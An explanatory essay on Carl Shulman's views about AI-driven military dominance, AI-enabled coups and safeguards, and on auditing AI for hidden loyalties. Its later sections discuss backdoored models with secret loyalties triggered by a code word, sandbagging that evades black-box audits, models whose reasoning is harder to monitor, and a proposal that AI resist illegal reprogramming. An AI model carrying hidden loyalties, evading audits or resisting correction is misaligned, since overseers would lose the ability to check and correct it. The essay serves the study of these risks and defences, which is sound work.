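# Carl Shulman on AI, concentration of power, coups and national security

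## Why does Shulman think a small lead in AI could become lasting dominance?

Carl Shulman is a researcher who studies how advanced AI would affect economies, governments and the balance of military power. He thinks a lead of a year or two in AI could grow into a permanent advantage over every rival, because machines that build more machines can multiply far faster than a human workforce. He studied philosophy at Toronto and Harvard and law at New York University, has advised the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and was a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

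Shulman made most of this argument in interviews. In June 2023 he explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel how AI could accelerate its own development, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, and how AI systems might seize power, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He discussed the economics and the military consequences with Rob Wiblin in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, released on June 27, 2024. Wiblin and Harris's companion episode, *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI (Part 2)*, followed on July 5. The views described here date from 2023 and 2024.

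Wiblin introduced Shulman as an independent researcher. Goldman reported in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy…* (2025) that Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, recruited him as director of research for Situational Awareness LP, a hedge fund that bets on the arrival of human-level AI. His employer's returns therefore depended on a forecast much like his own. According to Roytburg's *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (2026), the fund nearly collapsed in July 2026 but survived with about $10 billion.

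### From faster research to faster industry

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all the work that skilled people can do, including research and management. An intelligence explosion is the rapid acceleration of AI progress once AI does most of the work of improving AI. Shulman starts his case for expecting one with the history of computing. He told Patel that the labour needed to keep up the advance rose only 18-fold while the computation a dollar buys rose a millionfold. A millionfold increase is about twenty doublings and an 18-fold increase is about four, so the computation a dollar buys doubled four or five times for each doubling of labour.

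In those data, each gain takes more researchers than the last, which some people read as bad news. But if the computers themselves do the research, each doubling of computing also doubles the workforce, which is several times the increase that the next doubling requires. On those figures, if research speeds up in proportion to the workforce, each doubling takes about 58% as long as the one before: twelve months, then seven, then four.

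The cleanest data came from chips, but Shulman expects software progress to accelerate first, because a better algorithm can run immediately on every chip already installed, while a better chip design helps only the chips made afterwards. For him, the important threshold comes before AGI, when AI contributes about as much to research as humans do, so that a software doubling that used to take eight months takes four. He thinks the intelligence explosion will be well under way by the time AI matches people at everything.

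Robots would extend the acceleration to physical industry. At present, a country that builds more factories soon runs short of people to staff them, so each additional factory is worth less. Shulman argues that poor control software is a large part of what limits robots, and that abundant AI labour would improve it. Until there were enough robots, people would do physical work under the direction of AI managers. After that, industry could produce all its own inputs, and the most important number would be the doubling time, which is how long an automated economy needs to build a second copy of its machines, factories and power supply.

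He thinks this could fall to a few months or less, and he gave 80,000 Hours several benchmarks:

- An Nvidia H100 chip cost about $30,000, and Shulman puts its raw computing speed close to a human brain's. At $100 an hour, skilled labour earns that much in 300 hours.
- An industrial robot costs $50,000 to $100,000. With good enough control software it could replace several factory workers and pay for itself in well under a year.
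- The best solar cells in sunny deserts return the energy that went into making them in about two-thirds of a year. Another tenfold improvement would bring that near a month.
- Duckweed doubles in a couple of days and cyanobacteria in as little as twelve hours, so physics permits very fast self-copying.

These benchmarks establish different things. The chip figure measures financial payback, and it holds only while an hour of AI work sells for $100, a price that would fall quickly if AI workers became abundant. Shulman conceded that it also leaves out the cost of the factory. The chipmaker TSMC had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 against roughly $100 billion of plant and equipment, so a rush to expand would raise prices steeply. The solar figure is more useful because it measures a physical input, though the last factor of ten is a forecast. Wiblin objected to the duckweed comparison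 because larger and more complex organisms reproduce more slowly. Shulman agreed about the trend but attributed much of it to limits on food and the need to learn. Farmers with unlimited feed raise enormous chickens in six weeks, and the owner of a trained AI can copy it instead of waiting for a new one to learn.

### What a year's lead is worth

The physical limit on this growth is very high. Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 2 × 10^17 watts, while humanity uses about 10^13 watts. Capturing 5–10% of that sunlight would give eight billion people about 1.25 to 2.5 million watts each, which Shulman rounds to a million. A brain runs on 20 watts and a body on 100, so a million watts could power 50,000 brain-equivalents of AI or 10,000 human-scale robots per person. At $100 an hour around the clock, 50,000 brain-equivalents would do about $44 billion worth of work a year (Shulman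 rounds this up to more than $50 billion).

The calculation assumes hardware as efficient as a brain, which nobody has built. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. If an H100 matches a brain, the same energy budget would support about 1,400 brain-equivalents per person, which is far fewer but would still make the economy unlike any that has existed.

The advantage a leader could gain from this depends almost entirely on the doubling time. Shulman gives the example of twelve doublings in a year, which multiply the starting stock by 2^12, or 4,096. The other entries below use the same formula.

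| Time to double | Growth during a one-year lead | Growth during a two-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4,096 times | about 17 million times |
| 2 months | 64 times | 4,096 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 16 times |
| 1 year | 2 times | 4 times |

In the table, the leader and follower are assumed to start with equal industry, and the follower's industry doesn't grow until its own automation begins. If the leader's industry doubled every six months, a rival that started with four times as much would still be level with it after a year. A one-year lead means total superiority in the top row and something like an ordinary imbalance between great powers in the bottom one.

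The growth in the top row would also exceed the planet's limits. Multiplying today's energy use by 4,096 gives about a fifth of all the sunlight reaching Earth, well past the 5–10% that Shulman allows for. An automated economy that started at today's scale would reach the limits at around the tenth or eleventh doubling. The limit he worries about most is waste heat, which would warm the planet. A follower would reach the same ceiling a year later, and the gap would close. So a temporary lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses it before the follower catches up, and Shulman describes two ways it could do that.

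### Disarming a rival

One way to turn a small lead in AI into lasting dominance is to make the rival's weapons useless. Shulman compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which, as he recalls, Iraqi casualties outnumbered the coalition's by hundreds or even a thousand to one. He credits much of that to guided munitions that reliably hit their targets, a technological edge of only a few decades. An intelligence explosion might create a larger gap in a year or two.

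Nuclear deterrence, which means preventing an attack by being able to answer it with nuclear weapons, is the main reason an economic lead has not let one great power overrule another. Shulman thinks a country leading in AI could overcome it with huge numbers of weapons that need no human operator. These can be as small as a mouse or an insect, can work where an enemy jams radio signals, and could number in the trillions, or hundreds for every person on Earth. The leader could field thousands or tens of thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. It could also send very small drones across the border to find and sabotage nuclear weapons. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that it "might be no contest" against a country one or two years behind, and that the leader could disable the other side's forces without suffering or causing many casualties. A lead of that kind is a decisive advantage,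 meaning that rivals can no longer resist or deter the leader. Wiblin added that leaders might be more willing to disarm a rival if they could do it without bloodshed, because fewer people would have moral qualms.

The leader would have to neutralize nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons, because a few surviving warheads are enough to deter. The rival can put them on submarines, on trucks or in places nobody has thought to look. Interceptors can stop missiles that fly along expected paths, but not a bomb that arrives by ship. The leader would also have to rely on a system that could not be tested against the actual enemy before it was needed. And the rival would see the leader building the factories, so it could disperse its weapons, put them on hair-trigger alert or threaten to use them while they still worked.

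Judging from what he said, Shulman would probably reply that enough hardware makes the search easier, because submarines are hard to hide in an ocean full of small sensors. That is fair, but it makes the argument depend on the fastest doubling time in the table. Ten thousand interceptors for each of 500 missiles comes to five million interceptors, and it isn't obvious that a fourfold industrial lead would be enough to build those and also search every ocean and forest. If doublings take six months or more, nuclear deterrence probably survives a one-year lead.

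His timing is also a little imprecise. In his second interview with 80,000 Hours, he said deterrence would come under threat at about the point when AI automates AI research. But the interceptors and drones would come from factories that the research boom has yet to produce. On his own account, then, a rival's deterrent should survive past the research stage for at least as long as it takes to build those weapons.

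### Outgrowing a rival

A leader could also gain power without attacking anyone, by claiming resources that no one owns. Once growth reaches natural limits, power depends on who controls sunlight, materials and the capacity to shed heat, and these are largely unclaimed today. Sovereign territory covers a minority of the Earth's surface, and most sunlight lands on the oceans and Antarctica. Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system offers about two billion times as much energy and cooling capacity as Earth.

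These resources lie idle because using them costs more than they are worth. Self-copying machines would make them worth using. Shulman suggested that a state whose robots doubled every month could occupy the Moon and the asteroids before a rival one year behind had started, and that the rival could not evict it because the occupier would by then have far more equipment. Even if the rival later acquired exactly the same AI, it could stay behind indefinitely because no unclaimed resources would be left for its machines to expand into. This step in his argument explains how a technological lead could become lasting dominance. Claiming unused resources also faces fewer moral and political constraints than a disarming strike, because the leader invades nobody and the rival would have to fire first.

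Law only partly protects space from seizure. Shulman describes the Outer Space Treaty as making space the common heritage of mankind, though the treaty's phrase is "province of all mankind". The treaty forbids states to claim sovereignty in space, but it does not settle who may mine or build what there. Shulman would like states to agree on that before anyone can seize space.

Distance is a harder obstacle for a leader who is only a year ahead. The Moon is days away, but a fuel-efficient trip to the main asteroid belt takes more than a year, and the first machines to arrive would still have to start copying themselves. A richer industry could use faster trajectories. Still, a one-year lead seems more likely to give the leader a head start in the oceans, in Earth orbit and on the Moon than possession of the solar system. A rival with working nuclear weapons could also contest the leader's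 claim most easily in the oceans and near space.

### Would bottlenecks slow it down?

Shulman told 80,000 Hours that a transition of this general kind was "more likely than not" to clearly begin within 20 years. That estimate does not include the chance that one country would dominate the rest. He said most economists would consider even the transition much less likely. By his account, they doubt that growth will reach 30% a year, a common threshold for "explosive" growth, and some suggest that a billion times as many scientists might raise it only from 4% to 6%.

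Their main reason is the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol. When one sector becomes very productive, its goods become cheap, and the sectors that improve slowly come to make up most of the economy. Farming was once nearly all of the economy and is now a small part of it. If there were some work that AI couldn't improve, that work would eventually limit how fast the whole economy could grow.

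Shulman answers that many jobs proposed for the remainder, such as management, marketing and entrepreneurship, are ones people learn to do, so an AI that cannot do them is not yet AGI. If some remainder really does resist automation and begins as 1% of the economy, he argues that by the time it has grown to 99%, everything else will have expanded perhaps a thousandfold and people will be enormously richer. He also cites a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, *Explosive growth from AI automation*, which tested the usual objections numerically and, by his account, found that few rule out explosive growth without implausible assumptions.

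Much of the work that supposedly would still need humans consists of services people prefer to get from other people, such as waiting tables and looking after children. Those preferences could hold down measured GDP without slowing the production of solar panels, chips and drones. A country could therefore build an overwhelming arsenal even if its measured GDP grew modestly.

Limits on production itself are more serious. Epoch AI, a research group, put the question to Phil Trammell, an economist at Stanford, who doubts that research can run in parallel without limit. There is a ceiling on how much engineers can improve an assembly line in five minutes, however many of them work on it. If research speed rises only with the square root of the workforce, each doubling described above takes about 76% as long as the last, instead of the 58% calculated for speed that rises in proportion to the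 workforce. Progress would still accelerate, but less sharply, and under a hard ceiling like Trammell's the acceleration would eventually stop. He does not consider this objection decisive, however. Part of what limits human teams is the difficulty of dividing a project among separate people, and AI could reduce that difficulty by working as one much larger mind.

Trammell raised a second factor that could slow innovation. Innovators need a temporary monopoly to recover their costs, so if each invention displaces the last too quickly, nobody will pay for the next. This argument fits the market for AI models fairly well, but it applies less to a government that is paying for military superiority and does not need to make a profit.

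Shulman acknowledged that some processes take a fixed amount of time, however many workers are added. If a step in copying a factory meant waiting for a crystal to grow or a long experiment to finish, extra robots would not speed it up. He said he had looked for a step that would stop fast growth and had not found a good candidate.

Shulman's evidence from existing companies is weaker than he makes it sound. Tesla and Amazon grew by 30% to 50% a year while building real factories and warehouses, and he argues that chip firms hold back mainly because they fear a slump in demand and cannot train staff fast enough. Both constraints would ease in the world he describes. But a company growing 50% a year takes about 20 months to double, and one growing 30% takes nearly three years. Wiblin also noted that such firms draw on existing workers and suppliers, which an entire economy cannot do. These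 growth rates support the claim that an economy could grow much faster than today's, but they are far below monthly doubling, which still depends on the solar estimates and the examples from biology.

Many governments chose to slow down nuclear power, but Shulman thinks this is a misleading guide to whether they would slow down AI. No country became militarily helpless by declining to build reactors for electricity, he argues, and one permissive state, such as the United Arab Emirates, could host enough automated industry to put pressure on the rest. He does allow that an agreement among the great powers could slow AI considerably.

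### Would rivals sabotage the leader first?

The argument so far assumes that the follower doesn't interfere as the leader pulls away. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state that saw a rival seeking sole control of superhuman AI would sabotage the project, by cyberattack or if necessary by bombing data centres, and that the expectation of sabotage would deter everyone from trying. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

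Shulman gave his interviews before that paper appeared, but parts of them are relevant to it, and some support the other side. Discussing AI takeover with Patel, he said that giant server farms are few and easy to identify, and that someone could physically destroy them until the AI had something sturdier to rely on. The same is true of a leading country's data centres. He also told Patel that a major power left out of the expansion "would be helpless" before one that had gone through it, which would give the excluded government a very strong motive for sabotage.

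A follower may have little time to stop the leader. Early in an intelligence explosion most of the change is in software, and the follower might not know how far behind it has fallen. By the time automated factories make the lead visible, the leader may have spread its computers around and built defences for them. A government would have time to notice, threaten and act if doublings were yearly, but if they were monthly it could lose the chance while still debating the intelligence reports. Bombing the data centres of a nuclear-armed state also invites retaliation, because at this stage the leader's deterrent works as well as the follower's.

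Sabotage therefore looks most credible in the slower scenarios, where a short lead is worth least. In the fast ones, a follower that expects to be helpless within a year has reason to attack early, on poor information. Shulman's account of a leader quietly outgrowing its rivals leaves out this danger. He thinks the same fear gives every bloc a reason to make a deal before the race is decided. When the winner is uncertain, he told 80,000 Hours, each bloc would probably dislike being helpless more than it would like being dominant.

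## How could AI make a coup possible, and what safeguards does he propose?

Machines that could disarm a foreign rival could also overpower the citizens of the country that built them. Shulman discussed this danger in both of his 2024 interviews with 80,000 Hours. He starts from the idea that democracies survive because each faction expects to do better by following the rules than by breaking them. A party that loses an election gives up power because it expects the winners to treat it decently and expects a chance to beat them next time. Democracies also keep the army under civilian command and its generals out of party politics, so a leader who wants to ignore an election result can't count on soldiers to help.

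The soldiers matter because a coup depends on what people expect others to do. The researcher Tom Davidson described a typical military coup in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). A senior general orders battalions to seize important buildings, threatens anyone who might object and declares victory over the radio. People see that nobody is resisting, which makes the declaration more believable. If enough soldiers refuse early on, the declaration has no effect.

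### What automation removes

An AI-enabled coup is an illegal seizure of state power in which AI systems replace the people whose cooperation the plotters would otherwise need. Once machines do the work of soldiers and police, there are no longer people in those roles who might refuse. The outcome then depends on the machines' loyalty, meaning whose instructions or which rules they follow when these conflict.

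Shulman told 80,000 Hours that the whole change could happen "within one election cycle". Voters might elect a government while AI is marginal to national security and have no chance to replace it until robots do nearly all the fighting and policing. This would damage both the army's role as a check and the bargain between the parties. If the government in power during the transition can make itself irremovable, a party that loses that one election could lose all the later ones too, so accepting defeat would no longer be the safe choice.

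Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, worked this out in more detail. Shulman commented on their draft, so their agreement with him isn't independent confirmation. They identify three risk factors:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that military AI obey presidential orders. Under pressure from a foreign rival, the army deploys systems trained to follow both the law and the president, with no clear rule for when the two conflict.
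- **Hidden loyalty.** This is a concealed disposition to serve one party, which ordinary use and testing do not reveal. A company's chief executive could have it built into one generation of AI, which would then build it into the next, until it reached the army.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people have far better AI than anyone else and use it to hack the army's robots, or to design and build weapons of their own in secret.

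In the first case, nobody needs to be planning a coup when the systems go into service; that president or a later one could decide to attempt one afterwards. The third factor goes furthest beyond Shulman's account, because a private robot army would be dangerous even if the state's own army were still human.

The army wouldn't have to be fully automated either. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army didn't intervene. A more practical objection is that armies buy new technology slowly. Rose Hadshar, one of the three, told 80,000 Hours in a separate interview that slow adoption makes her more worried, because an army that has barely used AI will have little practice in vetting it if a crisis forces it to hurry. She seems right about the vetting, but slow purchasing would still help if it delayed automation past an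 election or two.

### Rulers who no longer need their people

Even dictators depend on citizens to serve in the army, run industry and pay taxes. Shulman argues that this gives rulers practical reasons not to rob, torture or kill the population. If armies and factories were automated, citizens would have to rely on the ruler's intentions and on pressure from abroad. He compares this to oil wealth, which Norway and Alaska share fairly broadly but narrow elites steal elsewhere.

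Wiblin suggested that rulers might still follow the law for their own protection. Shulman agreed, but said much depends on what a state builds into its robot police at the start. The robots could answer to one person alone, or also to a parliament, a politburo or the electorate, and the first arrangement might be very hard to change.

Shulman is much more optimistic about democracies. High taxes on work and investment shrink the economy, which limits how much governments redistribute today. In an economy limited only by natural resources, a government could auction those resources and hand out the proceeds with little harm to growth. Someone able to earn $500,000 a year in wages might receive $100 million a year from the auctions, and he thinks voters would insist on receiving it.

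Hadshar doubts that this would leave them with any power. In her interview she described a country that still holds elections, but where biased AI systems run by large technology companies help the parties choose candidates. The candidates compete by promising handouts, and voters are content because they are getting richer. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what people believe. Unlike workers today, who can strike, people living on handouts have nothing to withhold.

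Hadshar also reads the oil comparison less hopefully. By her rough figures, oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions were strong before the oil money came, or because it depended less on oil than the others did. Three examples can't settle which explanation is correct. If AI came to supply nearly all state revenue, every democracy would depend on it far more than Norway depends on oil. Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, raised a good counterexample: pensioners and the unemployed keep their votes although they produce little. Hadshar replied that most of the world doesn't live in democracies, and that AI-written media could change people's beliefs about who deserves a vote.

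Shulman and Hadshar could both be right, since citizens could be extremely rich and still have almost no say. Hadshar also takes coups seriously, and differs from Davidson mainly in giving more weight to wealth and control of information. The safeguards below may not prevent her scenario, because they work by detecting or blocking illegal acts, and her oligarchs may never break a law.

### The safeguards

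Shulman first proposes that automated forces should refuse illegal orders, as human soldiers already must. Wiblin's reason was that it is extremely unstable for all the equipment to follow the same general. Shulman added that refusal is worthless if the general can reprogram the machines, so they must also resist illegal attempts to change them. AI systems as capable as people could also report such attempts.

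The rules for these forces should need supermajority support, including the opposition's consent, because an ordinary majority usually belongs to the government in office, which the rules are supposed to restrain. Shulman's model is the US Federal Election Commission, where both parties have seats. No party may hold more than three of the six seats and most decisions take four votes, so the commission often deadlocks. If the parties deadlocked over military AI, the opposition would have real leverage if the forces stayed out of service until they agreed, but the supermajority rule would be nearly worthless if the executive could decide in the meantime.

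He also wants legislatures to pass the rules in advance and give supreme courts immediate jurisdiction over disputes. An ordinary constitutional case takes months, which is too slow to stop a coup that can be over in a day. But a fast ruling helps only if the machines follow it, so this safeguard depends on the first one.

More frequent elections would give voters a chance to react before a government entrenched itself. Wiblin noted that the United States would need a constitutional amendment, while in Britain an act of Parliament might be enough. Shulman spoke of change accelerating tenfold or a hundredfold. For each term to contain as much change as four years do today, a country would have to vote about every five months at the tenfold rate and every two weeks at the hundredfold rate. One extra election at a critical moment seems more realistic.

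Shulman's main hope for people under harsh regimes is emigration. This looks achievable because a ruler who no longer needs workers loses little by letting them leave, and other countries would be rich enough to take them in. Not being needed is also what puts these people in danger. Emigration requires other countries to be willing to accept them, and it fails if one regime comes to dominate everywhere.

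*AI-Enabled Coups* adds several safeguards that rely less on a machine's judgment. States could split command so that a general can direct large forces only through lower-ranking human officers, or require several officials to approve major orders and perhaps let a court veto them. They could buy from several independent AI developers, so that one corrupted supplier isn't enough for a coup. They could also install a simple hard-coded off-switch. More speculatively, they could bar fully autonomous weapons from firing on their own citizens.

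### When the authorities disagree

Shulman's hardest case is a constitutional dispute of a kind seen repeatedly in Latin America, where the president and congress made rival claims to authority, the supreme court backed one side or split, and the army decided who won. If the forces were automated, whoever wrote their rules would in effect have made that decision in advance.

Suppose a president cites an emergency, cancels an election and orders the forces to close the polling stations. Congress declares this illegal and orders the same forces to keep the stations open. The supreme court has a vacancy and splits evenly.

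| Rule built into the forces | What they do | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the president | Close the stations | Any president can cancel an election |
| Obey congress | Keep the stations open | A majority in congress could stage the coup instead |
| Obey the court's majority | Nothing, because there is no majority | Paralysing the court disables the forces |
| Act only if two of the three agree | Nothing | Deadlock favours whoever already holds office |

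"Obey the law" isn't in the table because the two sides disagree about what the law requires. The two-of-three rule looks best, since it denies both sides a robot army and leaves civilians free to hold the vote. It would need another rule to stop a president from waiting out the deadlock. In the United States a president's term ends on a fixed date even if there has been no election, and the president's command over the machines could end then too. The robot forces would also have to keep defending the country against foreign attack, which would tempt a president to call domestic opponents foreign agents.

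Shulman proposes exploring such cases in advance with AI help, having the rival factions audit the results together, and then approving the rules by a large supermajority. That is a good time to bargain, because nobody knows yet which side the rules will favour. But the rules can't cover every case, and a sensible usurper would look for one that the drafters had failed to settle. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that a leader with capable AI advisers could construct legal arguments that the military systems would accept.

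### Obedience or refusal

An AI that always obeys can serve a usurper, but one that can refuse orders and resist reprogramming is harder for anyone to control, including a lawful government trying to correct a fault. Shulman proposes that AI resist only illegal reprogramming, which requires it to judge what is illegal. If it judges badly, it could mistake a legitimate repair for an attack and resist it. That is close to what people fear from an AI takeover, and Shulman accepts that his proposal depends on first making AI reliably follow its intended goals.

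States could avoid the dilemma by not using AI in their armies. Shulman sympathises with campaigns for human control, but he thinks that in a world with thousands of robots per person, a country that kept AI out of its army would be close to disarming. He would welcome general disarmament, but a ban would need a way to stop the first country to break it.

Two AI companies have published rules that bear on this choice. Microsoft released a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026. The 37-page code is meant to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligence and to guide the company's models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). It requires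 models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026).

Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Anthropic gives much the same reason as Shulman, that power grabs used to need many people's help and AI could remove that check. But Anthropic does not want Claude to resist shutdown or retraining, even if somebody has hijacked the process. In that case Claude should stop helping and become passive. Anthropic therefore accepts the first half of Shulman's proposal and rejects the second, at least for its general-purpose models.

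Robots can accept being shut down and still refuse orders, just as a soldier who can be dismissed can still decline to shoot. A coup that needs robots to act fails if they do nothing. But a usurper could switch off the robots that refuse and install software that obeys. For now, it is probably better to let the robots refuse orders but leave the protection against reprogramming to people and locks. Any change to the software of a large force could require keys held by the executive, the legislature and the courts. Shutting the robots down would also need the agreement of several people, since a general who could disable the loyal robots without anyone else's approval might need only a few human battalions to seize power.

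### How long could seized power last?

Shulman had considered the longest-term version of this problem before the interviews. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argued that AGI would make it feasible for an institution to pursue fixed goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They examined which of the usual ways that governments fall would remain possible.

Rebellion becomes much less likely once the regime's essential supporters are machines that don't defect. An AI that carries out a leader's wishes can also be copied indefinitely, so it can continue after the leader dies. Copying also protects the AI's goals from corruption. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of damage, the chance that a majority are damaged is about 1 in 3,400. With five copies it is about 1 in 100,000. The goals could still drift as the systems learned new things,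 so the regime could restart old versions and have them vote on difficult decisions.

Ending a dictator's dependence on human supporters would probably do more to keep him in power than preventing death from ageing. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that, without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer, so dictators evidently lose power in many other ways. Shulman gave 80,000 Hours the example of Mikhail Gorbachev, who rose to the top of the Soviet system while thinking much of it terrible, and would not use violence to hold it together. A regime that used AI to select successors for loyalty would be less likely to promote somebody like him. It might also promote people who believed its propaganda, which Shulman thinks could drive the leadership into delusion. Such delusion would be bad for everyone living there, though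 it might make the regime easier for a competent rival to defeat.

The largest gap in the argument is that foreign rivals could defeat the regime. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because Germany lost a war. The claim that an institution could last millions of years assumes it has uncontested military and economic dominance, so a coup would not be enough in an ordinary country, but might be in one that already had a decisive advantage over its rivals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are more confident that an AI's goals can be stored than that AI can be given stable goals. They argue only that such permanence is feasible, and don't estimate how likely it is.

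The same techniques could make a democracy more durable. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest an institution that resists every change except those made through approved processes, such as voting or moral reflection. Its designers would have to get those processes right early, because a mistake in them could last as long as the institution.

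## How could anyone check whose orders an AI will follow?

Rules for automated forces are useless if somebody has secretly given the machines different ones. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that several dangers depend on the same technical question of how a system would behave in a rare crisis. Would it join other AI systems that tried to seize power? Would it side with its maker's chief executive against the law if the executive came into conflict with the government? Would it help a president against congress, or one member of an alliance against the rest?

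Testing may not reveal whose orders an AI will follow. Shulman pointed out that it is hard to stage such a crisis convincingly in training. A system could also behave perfectly for years and still have a hidden loyalty.

Shulman gives the example of a company that supplies AI to the US armed forces. He told 80,000 Hours in the second interview that, as far as the generals know, the supplier could one day give a code word and the military would start working for Google or Microsoft. An arms maker such as Boeing could also sabotage what it sells, but it would gain much less, because grounding the air force wouldn't give Boeing control of it.

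Shulman thinks this gives governments a strong reason of their own to fund research into better ways of checking whose orders an AI will follow. He is probably right about armies, which don't want to depend on a contractor's goodwill. But a president who wants personally loyal AI has reason to oppose that research, so legislatures may have to insist on it.

### Searching a finished model

Shulman doubts that the obvious method, examining the system before using it, would be enough, because it hasn't worked for ordinary software. He argues that if Microsoft put deliberate flaws into Windows, Russian or Chinese intelligence agencies would be unlikely to find them all. They could stop buying Windows if they found a flaw, but a search that turned up nothing wouldn't show that it was safe.

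He adds that intelligence agencies find many flaws, but not all the same ones. This suggests that many others remain unfound. Suppose two agencies each find 100 flaws in a program, and only 20 are on both lists. The second agency found a fifth of the flaws the first one knew about, so it probably found about a fifth of all the flaws, which puts the total near 500. Together the agencies have found 180 and missed about 320. This estimate assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, so the real total would be higher if somebody had hidden some of them on purpose.

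A trained AI model is even harder to read than a program, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that nobody wrote by hand. Since Shulman's interviews, several groups have measured how well auditors can check such models.

In 2025 Anthropic ran a blind auditing game. One group trained a model with a hidden objective, to please the automated graders used in training. Four other teams, who weren't told the objective, received the model and a representative sample of its training data. After an open-ended search, the organisers showed them one of the 52 odd behaviours the model had learned and asked for the underlying cause. Three of the four teams found the objective. That is encouraging, but Anthropic had asked the teams to look for a problem and given them some of the training data. A government buying a finished system might have neither advantage.

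In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with an AI system as the auditor. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it rarely admitted to when asked. The behaviours included flattery and a secret loyalty, which was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The auditor examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another AI model to generate many varied prompts, raised that to 58.0%.

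Repeating an audit helps less than these averages suggest, because the failures were concentrated in particular behaviours. If every run had an independent 35.5% chance of success, five runs would find the behaviour about 89% of the time. But with conversation alone, the auditor spotted a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and a habit of deferring to users in only 17. It recognised one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 run out of 16, and in 15 with the best of the other tools. A government would probably learn more by trying many methods than by repeating one.

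Some tools also created false leads. One tool, which adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because models often reported faults they didn't have. A false report of this kind could end an agreement between governments.

A real audit might do better or worse. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and it wrote only about 25,000 tokens per run (very roughly 19,000 words). A defence ministry could pay for a much larger audit. But the success rate, averaged over all the tools, ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models, and nobody knows which of those models an AI with a real hidden loyalty would resemble. The planted loyalty also affected everyday policy discussions, whereas a loyalty that mattered only during a coup might give an auditor nothing to notice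 beforehand.

Other experiments have shown the limits of black-box audits, in which the auditor can question a model but can't look inside it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues found that black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that were underperforming on purpose. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reported a similar failure with models that secretly favoured a particular party.

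In *AuditBench*, interpretability tools, which try to look inside the model, did worse than the best prompting tools, even though looking inside ought to help. On the models that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained most thoroughly not to confess, the auditor did slightly worse with interpretability tools than with conversation alone.

Anthropic's interpretability researchers are cautious too. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explained that their team had turned from trying to fully explain neural networks to work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that translate their internal activity into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, described a similar change of direction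 at Google DeepMind.

The other main way to catch a problem is to read a model's answers and written reasoning, and Lindsey worries that this will become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This method may therefore become less reliable before the tools for looking inside models are ready to replace it. For now, Shulman's doubts about inspecting a finished product look justified.

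He also suggested making a hidden loyalty harmless without finding it, perhaps by having several systems vote on what to do. Copies of one model wouldn't work, because they would all share the same loyalty. The systems would have to come from separate developers, most of them honest.

### Watching how it is made

If nobody can vouch for the finished model, every participating country or political party could send inspectors to watch the code being written and examine the training data. Each would need experts who could understand both, and they would have to be there from the start, because this method can't be used to check a model that one country has already built.

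Wiblin suggested that each side also retrain the model from the same data and confirm that it gets the same weights. Shulman thought this was too optimistic. A match would show that the model came from that code and data, but not that nobody had tampered with them. People have deliberately planted vulnerabilities in open-source software, where anybody can read every line. Even a record of every change and every meeting might not be enough, though Shulman thinks each additional record gives a saboteur another chance to slip up.

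Inspectors also couldn't read all the training data themselves, since Shulman notes that developers routinely train models on amounts that would take a human millennia to read. They would need AI to read it for them, and then they would have to trust that AI. Each party could use a simpler system it had built itself, which might be good enough to flag suspicious material for a person to examine.

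If joint construction fails, Shulman's next option is for the parties to share a simple, clear recipe for training an AI. Each party would train its own copy at home, where the others couldn't tamper with it. But every party would then have an AI that could help it build weapons of mass destruction. Each copy might also obey only its owner, whereas a single jointly built system could follow rules that everyone had accepted. Shulman expects more difficulties here than with one trusted system.

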